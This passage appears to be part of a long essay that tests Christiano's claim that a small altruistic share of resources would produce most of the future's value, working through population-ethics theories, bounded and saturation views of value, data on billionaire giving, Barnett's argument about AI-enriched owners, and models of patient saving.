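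Rawlette's own evidence about pain suggests that telling people about a bliss they have never felt might not do much to make them seek it. She describes the work of Paul Brand, who spent years developing gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could not feel pain in their hands and feet. The sensors warned the patients when they were doing something that might make them lose a finger or toe, but they did it anyway. Brand then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients preferred to switch it off. Rawlette concludes that the brain needs a signal that feels bad, because information about harm doesn't motivate people enough. If something similar is true of pleasure, people would have to change themselves before they had felt what would make the change worthwhile.

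Even someone who found the best experience would have no selfish reason to create other people to enjoy it. If the owner of the idle star spent her hundredth of its energy on perfect bliss, and got as much well-being per unit of energy as the altruist, *k* would fall from 1,000 to 100, because the other 99% of the star's energy would still do no good.

Rawlette doesn't think her theory supports egoism. She writes that when she is in pain, she feels that anyone who could help ought to, not that the pain gives a reason only to her. She assumes that other people's pain is similar. If the owner came to think this way about pleasure and acted on it, she might use the rest of her star to make other people happy. But she would then be acting on altruistic preferences, so the altruistic share would rise and *k* wouldn't need to fall.

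The theory gives the most reason to doubt that *k* is high if self-interested people also want to copy themselves. A galaxy's owner who had discovered the best experience, and wanted as many copies of herself as possible to have it, would use the galaxy much as an altruist who valued only pleasure would. If most self-interested people were like her, *k* would be close to 1. But a person would have to be able to have the best experience while remaining herself, and she would have to keep wanting more copies long after she had billions.

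## How the answer depends on the theory of value

Christiano's two reasons for expecting a high *k* concern how many happy people there are and how happy they are. On the total view, altruists can produce a lot of value through either one. Other theories combine number and happiness differently or count something else, so they can imply different answers for the same future.

### One future under several theories

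Suppose that 99 billion self-interested people own 99% of all resources and live very well, each with a well-being of 10. Altruists own the other 1% and use it to support a trillion people who are just as happy. On the total view, *k* is 1,000 and the altruists produce 91% of the value. They would also produce 91% by supporting ten trillion people with a well-being of 1, or 100 billion people with a well-being of 100, because the total would be the same.

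The table shows how much of the world's value would disappear without the people that altruists support.

| Theory | A trillion people at 10 | Ten trillion people at 1 | 100 billion people at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Average view | 0% | None: altruists lower the value by 89% | 82% |
| Critical-level view, threshold of 2 | 91% | None: altruists make the total negative | 93% |
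| Priority to the worse off | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Creating happy people is not good in itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the average view, a world is as good as the average well-being of the people in it. If altruists add a trillion people at 10, the average stays at 10, so they add no value. Adding ten trillion people at 1 would lower the average to 1.1. To account for most of the value, altruists who support a trillion people would have to make them about 2.1 times as well off as the owners. Christiano's claim therefore depends on altruists creating much happier people, and his point about large populations doesn't support it.

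The critical-level view counts a life's shortfall below a threshold, here 2, as a loss. The claim holds on this view unless altruists create lives below the threshold. They might do so by accident, since Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings could have negative value on such a view. Altruists who ran trillions of brief, blissful digital minds would then be doing harm, even though the total view would count those lives as good.

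Some people think a benefit matters more when the recipient is worse off. The table represents this by adding up the square roots of everyone's well-being, so raising someone from 1 to 2 is worth nearly three times as much as raising someone from 10 to 11. The claim still holds in all three cases, though on this view altruists do better by supporting many people modestly than fewer people lavishly. They would have more opportunities to do good if the self-interested economy left some people badly off.

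*Population Ethics*, an online survey of the main theories, discusses whether bringing more people into existence makes the world better if they would have good lives. On the view that it doesn't, the altruists' trillion people add nothing. Altruists could still help people who would exist anyway, but owners who already live very well don't need much help. On a strict version of this view, the claim that altruism creates most of the long-run future's value means almost nothing, because nearly everyone who will live then doesn't exist yet, and so there would be hardly any value for either group to create.

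Other moral traditions may give no answer. In *Utilitarianism*, a blog post critical of the case for having more children, John Q (2026) says that most of the explicit debate about population is among consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. He thinks Rawls's theory of justice avoids the issue and virtue ethics has little to offer on it.

Christiano exempted from his argument the theory that productive agents are valuable as such. This theory gives the opposite result from the total view. If competition forces both groups to put all their resources to productive use, *k* is about 1 and altruists produce about 1% of the value. They could produce even less if they were hedonists who used their share to create what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. But if the theory counts only conscious striving,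 and the owners' automation isn't conscious, *k* could be high again.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, mentions the "impossibility theorems" of population ethics, which show that no theory can satisfy every one of a set of principles that all seem obvious. Every theory, including the total view, therefore has to give up something that looks true, so strange implications alone are not enough reason to dismiss any of these theories.

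### A ceiling on value

One objection to the total view is that it can favor very risky gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the common-sense utopia, confined to our solar system, with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of leading to a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, where twice the resources can do twice the good without limit, the gamble is vastly better. Many people find this hard to accept, which is one reason to consider bounded views, on which value approaches a ceiling that no possible world can exceed.

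A simple bounded view gives a world with *N* good lives the value

*V* = 1 − exp(−*N*/*M*)

The ceiling is 1, and *M* determines how many lives it takes to get close to it. *M* lives reach 63% of the ceiling, 2*M* reach 86%, and 5*M* reach 99.3%. Each new life adds less than the one before, and after 5*M* lives, a new one adds less than a hundredth as much as the first.

If *M* is about 20 billion, the 99 billion owners supply 5*M* good lives and reach 99.3% of the ceiling. The altruists support another 50*M*, but they can add at most the remaining 0.7%, and raising *k* to a million wouldn't change that. The altruists' people make up most of the value only if the owners alone reach less than about half the ceiling, which requires *M* to be more than about 143 billion. If *M* is far greater than a trillion, the ceiling hardly matters and the altruists' share of the value returns to about 91%.

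The 0.7% figure is the value the world would lose without the altruists' people. If the owners disappeared instead, the world would lose even less, because the altruists' trillion lives alone would bring its value almost exactly to the ceiling. Each group is nearly redundant given the other, so the Shapley value would assign each about half the credit.

Altruists also contribute more if self-interest might fail to produce value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owners' resources will end up supporting only machines that feel nothing. The altruists' people then add about 11% of the expected value, which is far more than 0.7% but well short of half. Most of that 11% comes from the case where nobody else produces any value.

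### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if many different futures would be nearly as good as the best feasible one, and *fussy* if few would. To make this precise, they consider futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A view is fussy if fewer than about 1% of these futures achieve more than half of the best feasible value. This test bears directly on Christiano's claim because it measures how much value a society would produce without a serious effort by altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude, mainly by elimination, that most plausible views are fussy.

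Linear views are fussy because a mostly-great future would have to use most of the reachable resources in very particular ways. However, a total utilitarian might decide that it was most important to maximise the chance of producing infinite value. She would try the methods most likely to work first, so additional resources would help less and less. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a view would still be fussy, since a mostly-great future would require aiming at something very unusual. But on this view, a small group of altruists might achieve most of what was possible with only 1% of the resources.

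Bounded views, which look more easygoing, may be fussy if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe rather than to what humanity adds. The universe is enormous and probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. A small enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that such a view would be linear in practice, and therefore fussy.

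This step depends on the shape of the curve. With *V* = *N*/(*N* + *M*), the curve flattens gradually. If other civilisations already supply a million times *M* lives, another 5*M* or 10*M* add value almost in proportion to their number. But with the exponential formula, existing lives elsewhere reduce the value of the owners' and the altruists' lives by the same factor. If the owners supply 5*M* lives, the altruists still add only 0.7% of humanity's contribution, however many aliens there are. A defender of the argument could reply that nobody should set *M* so low for a whole universe, because everything humanity did would then be practically worthless.

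The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Much then depends on how the view combines good things with bad ones. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the ceiling, and that there is an equally deep floor for bad things. Suppose also that humanity settles all 10²² stars it can reach and devotes one star's worth of resources to bad things. If we apply the ceiling and the floor separately and then add the results, that one star cancels more than half of the best possible value. One star out of 10²² is the same proportion as four millionths of a cent out of the world's present wealth of $400 trillion.

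A view like this is fussy, but it doesn't support the 1% claim. The owners could have nearly reached the ceiling on good things, so the altruists would add almost no value by creating more happy people. To add much more, they would have to stop the owners from producing bad things, and using 1% of the resources efficiently wouldn't do that.

The remaining option is to subtract the bad things from the good ones, then apply the ceiling to the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this probably makes the view easygoing, but raise several objections. If millions of galaxies of good things exactly balanced millions of galaxies of bad ones, the future would be no better than extinction, and adding one utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. If the view has a very low floor or none at all, a small chance of a terrible future could also make extinction preferable. Any view that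 puts the ceiling on the difference humanity makes to the universe's value can also favour one option over another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

These are serious problems, but they don't settle how probable easygoing views are. Although only a narrow class of views is easygoing, those views could still be plausible. Someone who can't accept the 0.001% gamble might reasonably prefer a view that gives strange results when good and bad almost exactly cancel across millions of galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves find it intuitive that a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best, and they describe their conclusion as likely rather than certain.

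A fussy theory of value can also make the owners' world sound worse than it would be. A future that achieves only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be barren, according to a reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. Our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of that value even with all its harm and pain removed.

### A view that values variety

On nearly all existing theories of population, the best future would consist of as many copies as possible of the most efficient kind of happy life. *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft by MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, calls this the monoculture problem. It compares a world of many very different, excellent lives with a world of the same size in which everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first.

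Two common principles imply that the world of copies is better than the varied world. The first is that a world is better if some people are better off and nobody is worse off, so raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off person would improve it. The second is that only the number of people at each level of well-being matters. The improved world has the same number of people at each level as the world of copies, so the two are equally good, and the world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world. MacAskill rejects this conclusion. He argues that most of us, given an extremely long life, would choose many kinds of wonderful experience over endlessly reliving the best one, even if we would never get bored.

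His alternative places every possible kind of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights its own small region of the map with an intensity proportional to its well-being. The region's brightness increases with that intensity, but with diminishing returns and only up to a limit. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones. In a toy version with nine regions, an intensity of *x* gives a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1). A world containing only one kind of life can never exceed a value of 6, because its light spreads to at most five other regions, while a varied world can get close to 9.

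We can adapt the toy version to altruists and owners, ignoring the spread of light between regions. If the owners' lives supply an intensity of 99 to each of three regions and none to the other six, the owners produce a value of 2.97. If altruists with 1% of the resources produce as much well-being per unit of resources as the owners do, they have an intensity of 3 to distribute. By spreading it evenly over the six dark regions, they add a value of 2, or 40% of the combined value. If they produce twice as much well-being per unit, they add 3, which is just over half. On the total view, they would need to produce more than 99 times as much well-being per unit as the owners to create more than half of the value.

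This works only if altruists supply what the owners neglect. With 1,000 times the owners' efficiency, altruists have an intensity of 3,000. Putting it all into a region the owners already supply would add only about 0.01, while putting it all into one neglected region would add almost 1, or a quarter of the total. Altruists who followed the total view might do the latter by filling their galaxies with copies of a single blissful mind.

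It's also unclear how much of the range of possible experiences self-interested people would leave unrealized. Billions of people with different tastes would have many kinds of experience without aiming for variety. They would be more likely to miss experiences that no one could have while remaining human. If most possible experiences are of this kind, altruists could have a great deal left to do.

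The results for a small map may not hold for the full theory. Forethought prefers a version in which each experience lights up only a minute part of the map, and value grows almost in proportion to well-being until the number of near-copies is enormous. It suggests that a region might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to its limit. A future with 1.1 trillion people would then be far from saturation, and the altruists' share of the value would be close to the 91% it is under the total view. Variety would matter for the 1% claim only in a much larger future. If the universe is infinite, other civilisations may already have lit the whole map, and then neither group could make more than an infinitesimal difference.

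*Optimization and its Discontents*, a critical essay from the Cosmos Institute, argues that the saturation view requires a fixed structure for the space of possible experiences. The structure must specify how similar any two kinds of experience are, how much space each takes up and how much value each can contribute. MacAskill doesn't claim to have discovered such a structure. For now, he treats it as mathematics chosen to give plausible results, so it isn't independent evidence of how much of that space the owners would fill.

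The view also has troubling implications. In a comment on the Forethought newsletter, a reader objects that, once a region is saturated, it could be better to give one person a tiny pleasure of a new kind than to give many people lives of perfect bliss. If bad experiences saturate too, extra suffering of a familiar kind could count for almost nothing. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is how it treats very bad worlds.

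### Weighing theories against each other

Someone who is unsure which theory is right needs both a probability for each theory and an exchange rate between their units of value. Suppose she gives a 50% probability to the total view and 50% to the simple bounded view on which the owners reach 99.3% of the ceiling. If she treats the best feasible future as worth 1 on both views, the altruists' people account for about 2% of the expected value. If she assumes that the first good life is worth the same on both, they account for about 89%.

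Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in ordinary decisions. It seems absurd that learning that far more good is possible should make the view on which scale matters most almost irrelevant.

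They think it more plausible to put the theories on a common scale by equalising how much the value of outcomes varies on each theory, or by finding cases on which two theories agree. An unbounded view and a view with a ceiling but no floor agree about suffering, so suffering can provide a common scale for those two. The view with only a ceiling agrees about good futures with a view that has both a ceiling and a floor, which connects all three. Both approaches imply that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view, so this view should carry more weight in choices between good futures.

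The choice of method can reverse a practical decision. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a cautious option has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction. An ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious option is far better if the theories agree on the value of the best feasible future, and slightly better if one equalises the variation. The ambitious option is much better if one compares the theories in pairs. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw a strong conclusion about which method is right.

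The main objection to giving linear views more weight is that one theory can outweigh all the others even if it is improbable. In the example with the first good life as the common unit, altruists still account for 78% of the expected value when the probability of the total view falls from 50% to 10%. If they could support a thousand times as many people, a probability of 1% would be enough for them to account for more than 99%. The person would be nearly certain that value has a low ceiling, but this would barely affect her conclusion. The problem resembles the gamble on a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, which originally made bounded views attractive. By the same reasoning, a *superlinear* view, on which doubling the resources more than doubles the value, could outweigh the linear ones, though Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such views very implausible.

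They also mention a way to resist the swamping, which is to give each view a fixed amount of influence to distribute across possible worlds. Before learning what the universe was like, supporters of an unbounded view would want most of their influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. The unbounded view should therefore have very little influence in our world. If the simple bounded view prevails here instead, the altruists' trillion people would again add only about 0.7%.

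## What people do with wealth beyond their own needs

The value altruists add depends on the share of resources used altruistically, as well as on how efficient altruists are. Christiano deliberately chose a low figure, 1%, for that share. A simple economic argument suggests that it will end up close to 100%, because once people have everything they want for themselves, they will still want things for others.

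Many self-interested preferences are satiable: a modest amount of resources nearly satisfies them. A second home improves its owner's life less than the first did, and a tenth hardly improves it at all. Altruistic preferences can be linear, because the thousandth stranger someone helps may gain as much as the first. According to Forethought, people with both kinds of preference would spend most of their money on themselves while they had little. As they grew richer, each further dollar of their own consumption would add less, until a dollar spent on strangers mattered more to them. From then on, they would spend almost all additional wealth on strangers, so even someone with a weak wish to do good would spend nearly all of a large enough fortune on others.

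### How the result depends on the form of the preferences

Suppose someone spends *x* dollars on herself and *y* dollars altruistically, and wants to make

ln(*x*) + *by*

as large as possible, where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is one millionth per dollar. An extra dollar for herself adds 1/*x*, and an extra dollar for strangers adds *b*. If she spends $50,000 on herself, another dollar of her own is worth 20 times as much to her as a dollar for strangers, so she gives nothing. The two are equal when *x* is 1/*b*, or $1 million. She gives away everything above that, which is half of a $2 million fortune and 99.9% of a $1 billion fortune.

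If she cared a thousand times less about strangers, she would keep the first $1 billion, but she would still give away 99.9% of $1 trillion. How much she cares about strangers determines how rich she must be before she starts to give, but it hardly affects the fraction she gives once she is far richer than that. If everyone had preferences like hers and became millions of times richer, the altruistic share could approach 100%. Altruists would then produce most of the value even with an efficiency ratio of 1.

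Suppose someone wants to maximise ln(*x*) + *c* ln(*y*), where *x* is the wealth she keeps and *y* is the wealth she gives away. Doubling her giving always adds the same amount to this sum, whether she starts from $100 or $100 million. She does best by giving away the fraction *c*/(1 + *c*) of her wealth. If *c* is 0.01, she gives away about 1%, whether she owns $1 million or a galaxy. She might have such preferences because she cares mainly about having been generous for a person of her means, or because she thinks the first million lives she improves matter far more than the next million.

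If her self-interest is linear too, she maximises *sx* + *by*, where *s* is the value to her of each dollar she spends on herself. She gives away everything if *b* is larger than *s* and nothing if it is smaller. If we add ln(*x*) to represent her basic needs, she still gives nothing when *b* is smaller than *s*.

The marginal utility of altruistic spending could also diminish only slightly more slowly than that of self-interested spending. The third row of the table represents this with ln(*x*) + *gy*^0.1, where *g* is set so that she gives 1% of her first $1 million.

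| What she maximises | Given from $1 million | Given from $1 billion | Given from $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(*x*) + *by*, with *b* one millionth | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| ln(*x*) + *c* ln(*y*), with *c* = 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| ln(*x*) + *gy*^0.1 | 1% | 2% | 4.5% |
| *sx* + *by*, with *s* larger than *b* | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the third case, the fraction she gives eventually approaches 100%, but with a billion times her original $1 million she would still give only about 9%. For people to give away a large share of their wealth, their altruistic wants have to satiate much more slowly than their selfish ones, or they have to become rich beyond even the most extravagant forecasts.

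### What the very rich give today

Billionaires are the closest we have to a test case, since few of them could improve their lives much by spending more on food or housing. In 2025, Forethought put their total wealth at about $16 trillion. If that wealth earned 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion annually without becoming poorer. They gave about $50 billion, or 6% of that amount. Forethought also reports very little correlation between wealth and the proportion people give to charity, and suggests the correlation might be negative within rich countries.

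Billionaire wealth has grown considerably since then. Forbes counted $20.1 trillion in its 2026 list, up from $16.1 trillion a year earlier, and UBS (2026) estimated $19.7 trillion. Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026) gives $15.1 trillion for 2025, so the size of the rise depends partly on the source. On the Forbes figures, giving would have had to reach about $63 billion a year to stay at 6% of the assumed return.

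The most detailed recent figures on giving cover the 400 richest Americans. *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition, reports that they have given away at least $366 billion over their lifetimes, $47 billion more than the previous year's total. Their combined wealth rose by $1.4 trillion in a year. Their lifetime giving equals 4.4% of their wealth with past gifts added back in, down from 4.6% in 2025 and 5% in 2024. More than 40% of them have given less than 1%. George Soros has given 74% and Warren Buffett 33.5%.

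If these people had the quasilinear preferences in the first row of the table (a satiable part plus a linear one), anyone past their threshold would give away practically all of each new dollar. Recorded gifts in fact rose by about three cents for each dollar the group gained. The $47 billion is a larger share, 12%, of a 5% return on the group's $8 trillion. Both percentages are approximate, because the total includes the past gifts of people who join the list and loses those of people who drop off.

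The richest are not the most generous either. In a table of Forbes data from ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026), Buffett is the only one of the ten richest Americans who has given more than 5%. A scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) was surprised that only 19 of the top 50 American donors of 2025 were among the 400 richest, since the richest have the most to give. He concluded that philanthropy is a higher priority for some of them than for others.

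These figures could understate how much the very rich will eventually give. Forbes counts only money that has reached charities, so it leaves out money still in private foundations and pledges such as Buffett's to give away more than 99% of his wealth. Some people give mainly when they die. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that American bequests came to $62 billion in 2025, including $3.1 billion from the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who died seven years earlier. Giving well also takes work. Bridgespan's *Slow Philanthropy* describes obstacles such as the psychological shift from building a fortune to giving it away. When stock prices add a fifth to someone's wealth in a year, her giving could lag behind even if she means to give it all away.

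The list also leaves out people who gave away so much that they no longer qualify. The poorest person on the list has $4.4 billion, and Soros has $8.6 billion left. If he gave away half of that, he would fall off the list, and his 74% would no longer raise the average.

The figures may overstate altruism. Donors may want prestige or influence, and Forbes' totals don't separate gifts that save lives from gifts that put the donor's name on a museum. But altruism can also motivate spending that nobody records as charity. Nearly three-quarters of the billionaires in UBS's survey plan to put more money into "moonshots", risky projects that could transform an industry. Fakti.bg's *For the First Time Ever, the Number of Billionaires Has Surpassed 3,300* lists research on extending human life as one example. A billionaire who funds such research may want to help everyone, to make a profit or to live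 longer.

Income alone doesn't explain how much ordinary people give either. Americans gave 1.22% of their aggregate income to charity in 2021 and Canadians 0.55%, according to Fraser Institute figures cited by Fortune (2026). Both countries are rich, so much of the difference probably comes from customs, taxes, religion or what people expect government to pay for. All of these could change completely before anyone has wealth on the scale of a galaxy.

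Even perfect data on today's giving couldn't settle what people would do with cosmic wealth, because preferences too weak to noticeably affect their spending now could determine nearly all of it then. Suppose two people both have the logarithmic preferences in the second row of the table, with *c* at 0.01, and both value every altruistic dollar at an additional one trillionth of a unit. The second person also values every dollar spent on herself at an additional two trillionths. With $1 billion, each gives away about 1%, and nobody could tell from their accounts which was which. With a million times as much, the first gives away 99.9% and the second about 0.001%.

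The data count against the simplest version of the argument, in which people give away everything they have beyond a few million dollars. They provide much less evidence about whether there is a threshold above the largest fortunes so far. That depends on whether anyone has self-interested wants that can keep absorbing resources indefinitely.

### Wants that might never run out

Forethought considers linear self-interest coherent. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000. If she had to buy the energy to stay alive, a whole planet could be worth almost twice as much to her as half a planet, even though the second half would hardly improve any particular day.

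Even a very long life would use little of a galaxy's energy. Someone who used a megawatt of power, about ten thousand times what a human body runs on, for ten billion years would consume less energy than the Sun gives out in a thousandth of a second. She would need to care about years almost inconceivably far beyond that to use up a galaxy on her own lifespan. She would also have no reason to buy extra years if the law guaranteed them to everyone. Making copies of herself could use up a galaxy much sooner, and if she always cared more about the next copy than about the next stranger, she would never start to give.

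Growth might also fail to satisfy the desire for rank, because only one of two rivals can be the richer, however wealthy both become. Forethought imagines people who want to own more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals do. Whether this desire crowds out altruism depends on the form of the altruism. Suppose coming first is worth 10 units of utility to the woman with quasilinear preferences, as much as a 22,000-fold increase in her own spending. At one millionth of a unit per altruistic dollar, she would give up only $10 million of her giving to come first, a trivial part of a cosmic fortune. If her altruism were logarithmic, with *c* at 0.01, cutting her giving by 99.9% would lower her utility by only 0.07 units, so she would gladly do it to win. A desire to increase the size of her lead would be harder for growth to satisfy, because each further installation would be worth as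 much to her as the one before.

Competition for rank could also lead people to give more. Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* describes a measure, announced in 2026, that takes account of donations. If the very rich competed over such a ranking, they would give more without becoming more altruistic. They would have little reason to ask whether the money did any good, since a useless gift would raise their rank just as much.

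Collectors already spend sums that would have been impossible for their grandparents. Altrata's census covers billionaires' "passion assets" and their growing investments in sport, and BOL News' *Who are the world’s 34 newest wealthiest individuals?* mentions a $4.5 billion deal for control of two Minnesota basketball teams. Such purchases show that self-interested spending can grow along with fortunes, although some buyers also hope for a profit. When someone buys a team, the seller receives the money and can give it away, so society as a whole loses nothing that altruists could use. But someone who collected galaxies, or filled them with shrines to herself as Forethought imagines, would be holding resources that altruists needed.

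It is unclear how common such wants would be. Few people today say they would like a million shrines, but few have had reason to think about it. The argument from diminishing returns is strongest for comfort, health and pleasure within an ordinary human life, which most people care about most. It is weaker for what people might want once they had all of these. Forethought expects advanced technology to create new ways to spend money selfishly, which people could use to get more life, more copies of themselves or more territory if they wanted them.

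Ideological preferences may be a bigger obstacle, because they can be linear without being selfish. Suppose the woman with quasilinear preferences also wants as much of the universe as possible to remain an untouched nature preserve, and values each dollar's worth of preserve 1% more than a dollar's worth of help for strangers. Once she has her $1 million, she spends all the rest on the preserve. By Christiano's standard, she might produce no more value than someone who left the galaxies idle out of laziness.

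Forethought accepts that if people decide deliberately how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to whichever preferences diminish most slowly. It concludes that people will probably spend a larger share altruistically than they do today, but considers the argument a weak reason to expect them to spend most resources that way. A person with a small linear preference for something worthless could end up devoting nearly everything to it, for the same reason that a person with a small linear concern for others could end up devoting nearly everything to them.

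### Barnett's prediction and the replies

Barnett (2023) argues in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* that we should expect selfishness to last. He argues that AI systems that do what people want will be like servants and will mainly make their owners much richer. To predict what the owners will do with that wealth, he looks at how people spend money now. Gifts and charity accounted for 3.1% of the median American household's spending in 2019. People are many times richer than their ancestors and still care mostly about themselves, their families and their friends.

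Barnett sees no obvious harm in people spending money on themselves rather than on one another if everyone is rich. He worries about beings who have no say in these choices. Many people privately admit that they dislike the suffering of farm animals, yet they eat meat because giving it up would be a sacrifice. He expects people to settle other star systems for a return on their investment, not out of a duty to fill the universe with happy beings. He also doesn't think the makers of AI systems will solve the problem by building benevolent ones, because customers will want AI workers that work for them, just as employers want from human workers now.

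One commenter replied that selfish consumption has diminishing returns. Asked to picture it a million years from now, he thought that selfish desires would be easily satisfied and that moral values, on which any amount of resources can be spent, would dominate. He agreed that economic competition favours those who are good at accumulating resources, but pointed out that they can still choose how to use their gains once the rush is over. He worried less about selfishness than about philosophical mistakes and about rivals wasting much of the universe on conflict.

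Barnett answered that it was very unclear whether selfish preferences could be satiated. He said that growing richer hadn't obviously made people more altruistic, at least in the share of income they gave to charity, though he acknowledged this was complicated. He also thought that people exaggerate how much moral reasoning has shaped history, compared with ordinary economic forces.

His evidence fits the nearly logarithmic preferences in the table's third row better than the preferences in the first. If a billionaire's 5% return is about 4,000 times what a median household spends, and the household gives 3.1%, the third row implies that the billionaire gives about 7%, close to Forethought's estimate of 6%. The match is only suggestive, because the household figure includes presents to relatives and many curves could pass through two points. But it is closer than the first row's figure, which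 would be about 99.9% for a billionaire who had passed her threshold when she was as poor as that household.

Another commenter doubted that consumers would decide how future resources are used. He expected power-seeking corporations and governments to have most of the influence, and didn't expect them to pursue impartial value either. If he is right, household budgets and billionaires' donations are poor guides to the future, but the altruistic share would be no higher.

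One hopeful argument is that people sometimes pay to have their own behavior restrained. Someone might buy an AI system that tricked her into sticking to her exercise plan, and a society might build one that limited its members' selfishness for the sake of their children and grandchildren. Such systems could plausibly help with problems that people already regret causing. They would do less for strangers who could exist but don't, because hardly anyone regrets failing to create them.

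Even if Barnett is right that most resources will go to selfish consumption, altruists could still produce most of the value if the efficiency ratio *k* is high enough. With an altruistic share of 3.1%, *k* would have to be above about 31, compared with 99 for Christiano's 1%. However, some of the household's 3.1% goes to friends and relatives, and much of the rest goes to causes that do little for the kinds of value Christiano had in mind.

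## Whether patience and competition favour altruists

How much today's rich give away would matter less if wealth eventually passed to a different kind of person, as Christiano expected. He thought that competition favours people who care about the distant future, and that their wishes for it are mostly altruistic. He therefore thought people were essentially mistaken when they said, as he often heard, that only an extraordinary effort could prevent a future of cutthroat competition and vanishing empathy.

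### Why selfishness might lose its advantage

Almost any long-term goal gives people the same reasons to stay alive, gather resources and defend them. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the altruist spent everything on making people happy now, her rival would take the galaxies. She would instead expand as aggressively as he did, or join with others to stop him, and create happy people once her share was safe. Until then the two would behave alike, so natural selection would not favour him over her.

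Evolution seems to have favoured self-interest so far, and Christiano offered two explanations. The first is that animals, including humans, rarely plan backwards from a distant outcome. They follow drives whose effects are mostly close at hand. A creature that can't reason its way to having many descendants will have them only if it directly wants the things that lead to them, so selection has favoured those wants. Christiano saw a similar pattern in organisations, where those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to grow as a means to other ends without compromising their values.

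His other explanation is that people pass on their values poorly. Children form their own values, and a foundation that wants to expand has to hire staff, who gradually make its values more like those of the general population. A goal that disappears within a generation or two can't accumulate influence.

Both limits could disappear if people built machines or organisations that planned over long periods and kept their goals. Selection would then no longer favour selfish goals over other goals, but it would still favour patience. Patient investors end up richer. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and may use their political power to shape the next century's government rather than to win current disputes. Christiano concluded that after a thousand years of efficient selection, the most influential people would be those who had cared at the start about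 what would happen in a thousand years, which he called "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

### How long saving would take

The economist Philip Trammell has worked out much of the theory of patient giving. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) begins with a standard model of a household that lives entirely off a fund earning interest at a rate *r*. The household gives less weight to well-being the later it comes, discounting it at a rate *δ* a year. If its well-being each year is the logarithm of what it spends, it does best to spend a fraction *δ* of its wealth every year, whatever the interest rate. Its wealth then grows at the rate *r* − *δ*.

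We can use this rule to see how fast patience pays. Suppose everyone earns 5%, a patient group discounts the future at 1% a year, and everyone else discounts it at 2%. The patient group's wealth grows at 4% and everyone else's at 3%. The ratio between the two fortunes is multiplied by *e*^(0.01*t*) after *t* years. A group that starts with 1% of all wealth has 1/99 as much as everyone else, so it catches up when

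*t* = ln(99) / 0.01 ≈ 460 years

The patient group would have 10% of the wealth after about 240 years and 99% after about 920. Its starting share matters little because the growth is exponential. The table shows how many years the group would take to own half of the wealth.

| Starting share | Gap of 0.1 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,600 | 460 | 150 |
| 0.01% | 9,200 | 920 | 310 |
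| One millionth | 13,800 | 1,380 | 460 |

These times are based on logarithmic utility, where the value of an extra dollar halves each time spending doubles. If it fell to a quarter instead, both groups would want to spread their spending more evenly over time. The same gap in patience would then produce half the gap in saving, and the 460 years would become 920.

At the other extreme, altruists with nearly linear preferences have little reason to spread out their spending. Under Trammell's formula, if they are also patient enough, they have no best plan, because waiting another year always looks better than spending. They would do no good if they saved forever, however much they owned, so in practice they would need a point at which to start spending, such as the end of space settlement or a fall in returns.

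Market prices suggest that impatient people sell rights to the distant future cheaply. In a podcast episode on patient philanthropy by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), Trammell says that a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as owning it outright, so the right to everything after the first century costs about 10% of the full price. If the same relationship held for the next hundred years, the right to everything after the second century would cost about 1%.

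Trammell cites papers from the 1980s by Becker and by Ryder in which the most patient members of society can end up with all the wealth. Later work by Gollier and Zeckhauser found that interest rates fall as patient people come to do most of the lending, so resources in the distant future would become more expensive to buy. In the logarithmic model, lower rates slow the growth of both groups' wealth equally and leave the 460 years unchanged. But the model leaves out wages. People who save nothing can still earn a living and vote, so a group that owned most of the capital would not necessarily direct most of the resources.

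### Keeping the money and its purpose

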